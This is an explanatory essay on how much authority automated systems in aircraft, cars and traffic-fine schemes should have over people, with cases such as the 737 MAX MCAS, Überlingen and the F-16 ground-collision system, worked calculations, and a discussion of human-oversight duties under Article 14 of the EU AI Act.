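Designers should limit an automated system's authority to what a person can undo with the control they are likely to reach for first. On the updated Boeing 737 MAX, that is the control column.

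Authority limits have a cost, which is easy to see in a car. Suppose a steering fault pushes a car sideways from the middle of its lane with an acceleration of a, and it has 0.8 metres to spare. It reaches the line after

√(2 × 0.8 ÷ a) seconds.

If the system can command 3 metres per second squared, that takes 0.73 seconds, and most drivers using assistance would respond too late. With a limit of 0.3, it takes 2.3 seconds, and most would respond in time. But at 20 metres a second, a car with that limit can follow only bends with a radius of at least 20² ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1,330 metres, so the system would be useless on an ordinary country road.

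Where a system needs more authority than a person can safely counter, a separate monitor can watch it and switch to a simpler controller. Engineers call this runtime assurance. The main controller may be a neural network that nobody can test completely, while the monitor and the backup can be simple enough to test thoroughly. The monitor must switch while the backup can still prevent harm. If the backup brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres a second needs

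20 × 0.3 + 20² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 39 metres

to stop. A monitor that waits until 25 metres remain will correctly detect the danger and still fail to prevent the crash.

The monitor also needs its own information, or it may repeat the main system's mistake, as the second computer did on Qantas 72. In a car, a monitor that uses the main system's camera may miss the same lane line.

People also need to know what the machine is doing. Several people who commented on the MAX redesign wanted an indication whenever MCAS was active. The FAA declined because pilots can see and hear the trim wheels turn, and another signal could distract them during a near-stall. This makes sense when MCAS is working properly, but pilots can mistake the turning wheels for routine speed trim, as the captain of the earlier Lion Air flight did. A message that identifies the broken part, such as "AOA FAIL", is more useful than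 a sign that something is moving.

The best override is often an action people take without thinking. On the redesigned MAX, pulling the column still does not stop the trim motor while MCAS is acting, but it is now always enough to let the pilot control the nose. Pressing the accelerator to cancel false braking does not come as naturally, and most drivers in the simulator experiment failed to do it.

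### When the machine is right

The drawback of easy overrides is that people also use them against automation that is working correctly. In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. A device called a stick pusher moved the controls forward to lower the nose and recover from the stall. The captain pulled against it, and the plane crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

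In 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. The airliner's collision-avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller and hit the cargo aircraft, whose crew had obeyed their own system's instruction to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. International procedures now direct pilots to follow the system when its instructions conflict with a controller's.

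The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive while his instructor was still shouting at him over the radio.

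By the early 2020s the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft and eleven pilots. These are their own counts, but a fighter diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly crash without it. The pilot can cancel a recovery by holding down a paddle switch on the stick. Pilots switch off a system when they expect constant false alarms, so the designers made this one wait until the last moment to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying.

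A simple calculation helps to decide when a machine should prevail. Let q be the probability that the machine is right when it acts against a person, B the harm it prevents if it is right, and C the harm it causes if it is wrong. Acting is better on average if q × B is greater than (1 − q) × C, which means

q > C ÷ (B + C).

Suppose a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pull-up. The ground-collision system then has to be right in only about one of every 1,000 activations. The original MCAS was closer to the reverse. It made the control column heavier in rare manoeuvres, but a false activation could destroy the aircraft, so it had to be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why the ground-collision system should have final authority and MCAS should not. A quick way to cancel also reduces the harm from a false activation, so a well-designed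 override can justify giving the machine more authority.

### Steering, braking and stopping safely

UN vehicle regulations, which the United States does not use, apply some of these ideas to cars. Under Regulation No. 79, on steering, a driver must be able to override lane-keeping assistance with no more than 50 newtons (about 11 lb) of force. By comparison, the first officer of Lion Air 610 was pulling with 93 lb of force by the end. Regulation No. 171, for newer Level 2 systems, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and give increasingly strong warnings if not. If the driver still does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop.

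Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The system must ask the driver to take over, and must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a stop. The driver can take control by steering or braking, but the system may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. This exception is narrow, and it depends on the car detecting the danger correctly.

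At 130 km/h, a self-driving car travels 361 metres during a ten-second warning for the driver to take over. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 163 metres to stop. The system must therefore be able to drive safely for more than half a kilometre after the warning begins, which requires backup sensors, brakes and steering. A severe fault may force the car to stop sooner.

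None of this helps with a silent failure, in which the system gives no warning. An independent lane monitor is the obvious remedy, but for ordinary Level 2 cars it is still more a proposal than a proven safeguard.

Driverless vehicles must reach a minimal risk condition without help, and the safest one depends on what has happened. After a sensor fault, the vehicle should usually leave the traffic lane, but after a collision it is usually safer to follow Koopman's rule and stay still until the system has located everyone nearby.

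Police and fire crews also need overrides that let them move a driverless car or keep it still. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires driverless cars to have a two-way voice link for emergency responders. Authorities can also send an electronic message telling a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company must relay that instruction to its cars within two minutes. These measures are a reasonable response to blocked streets, but a crew working under a car also needs a control on the vehicle that physically prevents it from moving.

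### Safeguards for fines

Authorities have weeks to correct a wrong fine, so they do not have to rely on quick reactions. The following measures would help with the errors that reviewers and appeals miss. The evidence for them comes mostly from individual cases rather than controlled trials.

| Safeguard | What it corrects | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see the sign, map and timetable as well as the photograph | Wrong limits, places and times | Proposed; reviewers already reject faults they can see |
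| Payment and deadlines stop during a challenge | Pressure to pay a wrong fine | English councils do this for formal challenges |
| A separate log of what each sign displayed | Cameras that lag behind their signs | Proposed as a routine check; one driver's dashcam did the same job in England |
| Random audits that include paid fines | Errors nobody reports | A routine audit in Singapore uncovered 1,523 wrong tickets |
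| A threshold that halts the camera | Faults that produce many tickets quickly | Proposed |
| Automatic refunds to everyone affected | Losses of people who did not appeal | Singapore and Alexandria both used them |

A halt threshold could be simple. If a camera averages ten tickets a day and the offences are independent, it would issue 20 or more by chance on about one day in 290. Two such days in a row would occur by chance about once in 230 years, so they are a good reason to stop sending notices and check the settings. A festival or new roadworks could also trigger the halt, but a short delay does little harm because the authority can still post the valid tickets afterwards.

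This check would miss slow faults. At the school camera in Alexandria, about one ticket in 60 was wrong. A random audit of 100 tickets would have had an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one error if the auditor had compared the ticket times with the school's timetable.

Variable speed limits need the same kind of comparison. If each sign records what it displayed and when, software can check every camera record against that log before anyone receives a notice. The log has to come from the sign because a copy of the camera's settings would contain any errors in those settings.

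Everyone ticketed because of the same fault should get a refund, because few people challenge a ticket and win. Authorities also have to remove the penalty points and recalculate any later fines that the wrong ticket increased. South Australia refused to refund people who had already paid, which penalised those who responded promptly.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a decision. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

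The reference to a safe state matters because the cutout switches on Ethiopian Airlines 302 stopped MCAS but left the aircraft badly out of trim. But Article 14 does not set a time limit for an override to work, or require a particular test to show that ordinary people can use it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as some decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

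Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws. The European Commission must still take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI under those laws. Whether Article 14 covers traffic cameras is less clear. The list of high-risk uses includes some law-enforcement systems and safety components for managing road traffic, but it does not mention cameras that issue fines. A system that recognises phones might be covered if it evaluates evidence in a criminal case, which could depend on how a country classifies the offence.

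The Act also excludes simple software that only follows rules written by people. A radar that compares a speed with a fixed limit is therefore unlikely to count as AI, and so is a program like Robodebt's that divides annual income by 26. Many of the worst errors in automated fines and debts came from this kind of software.
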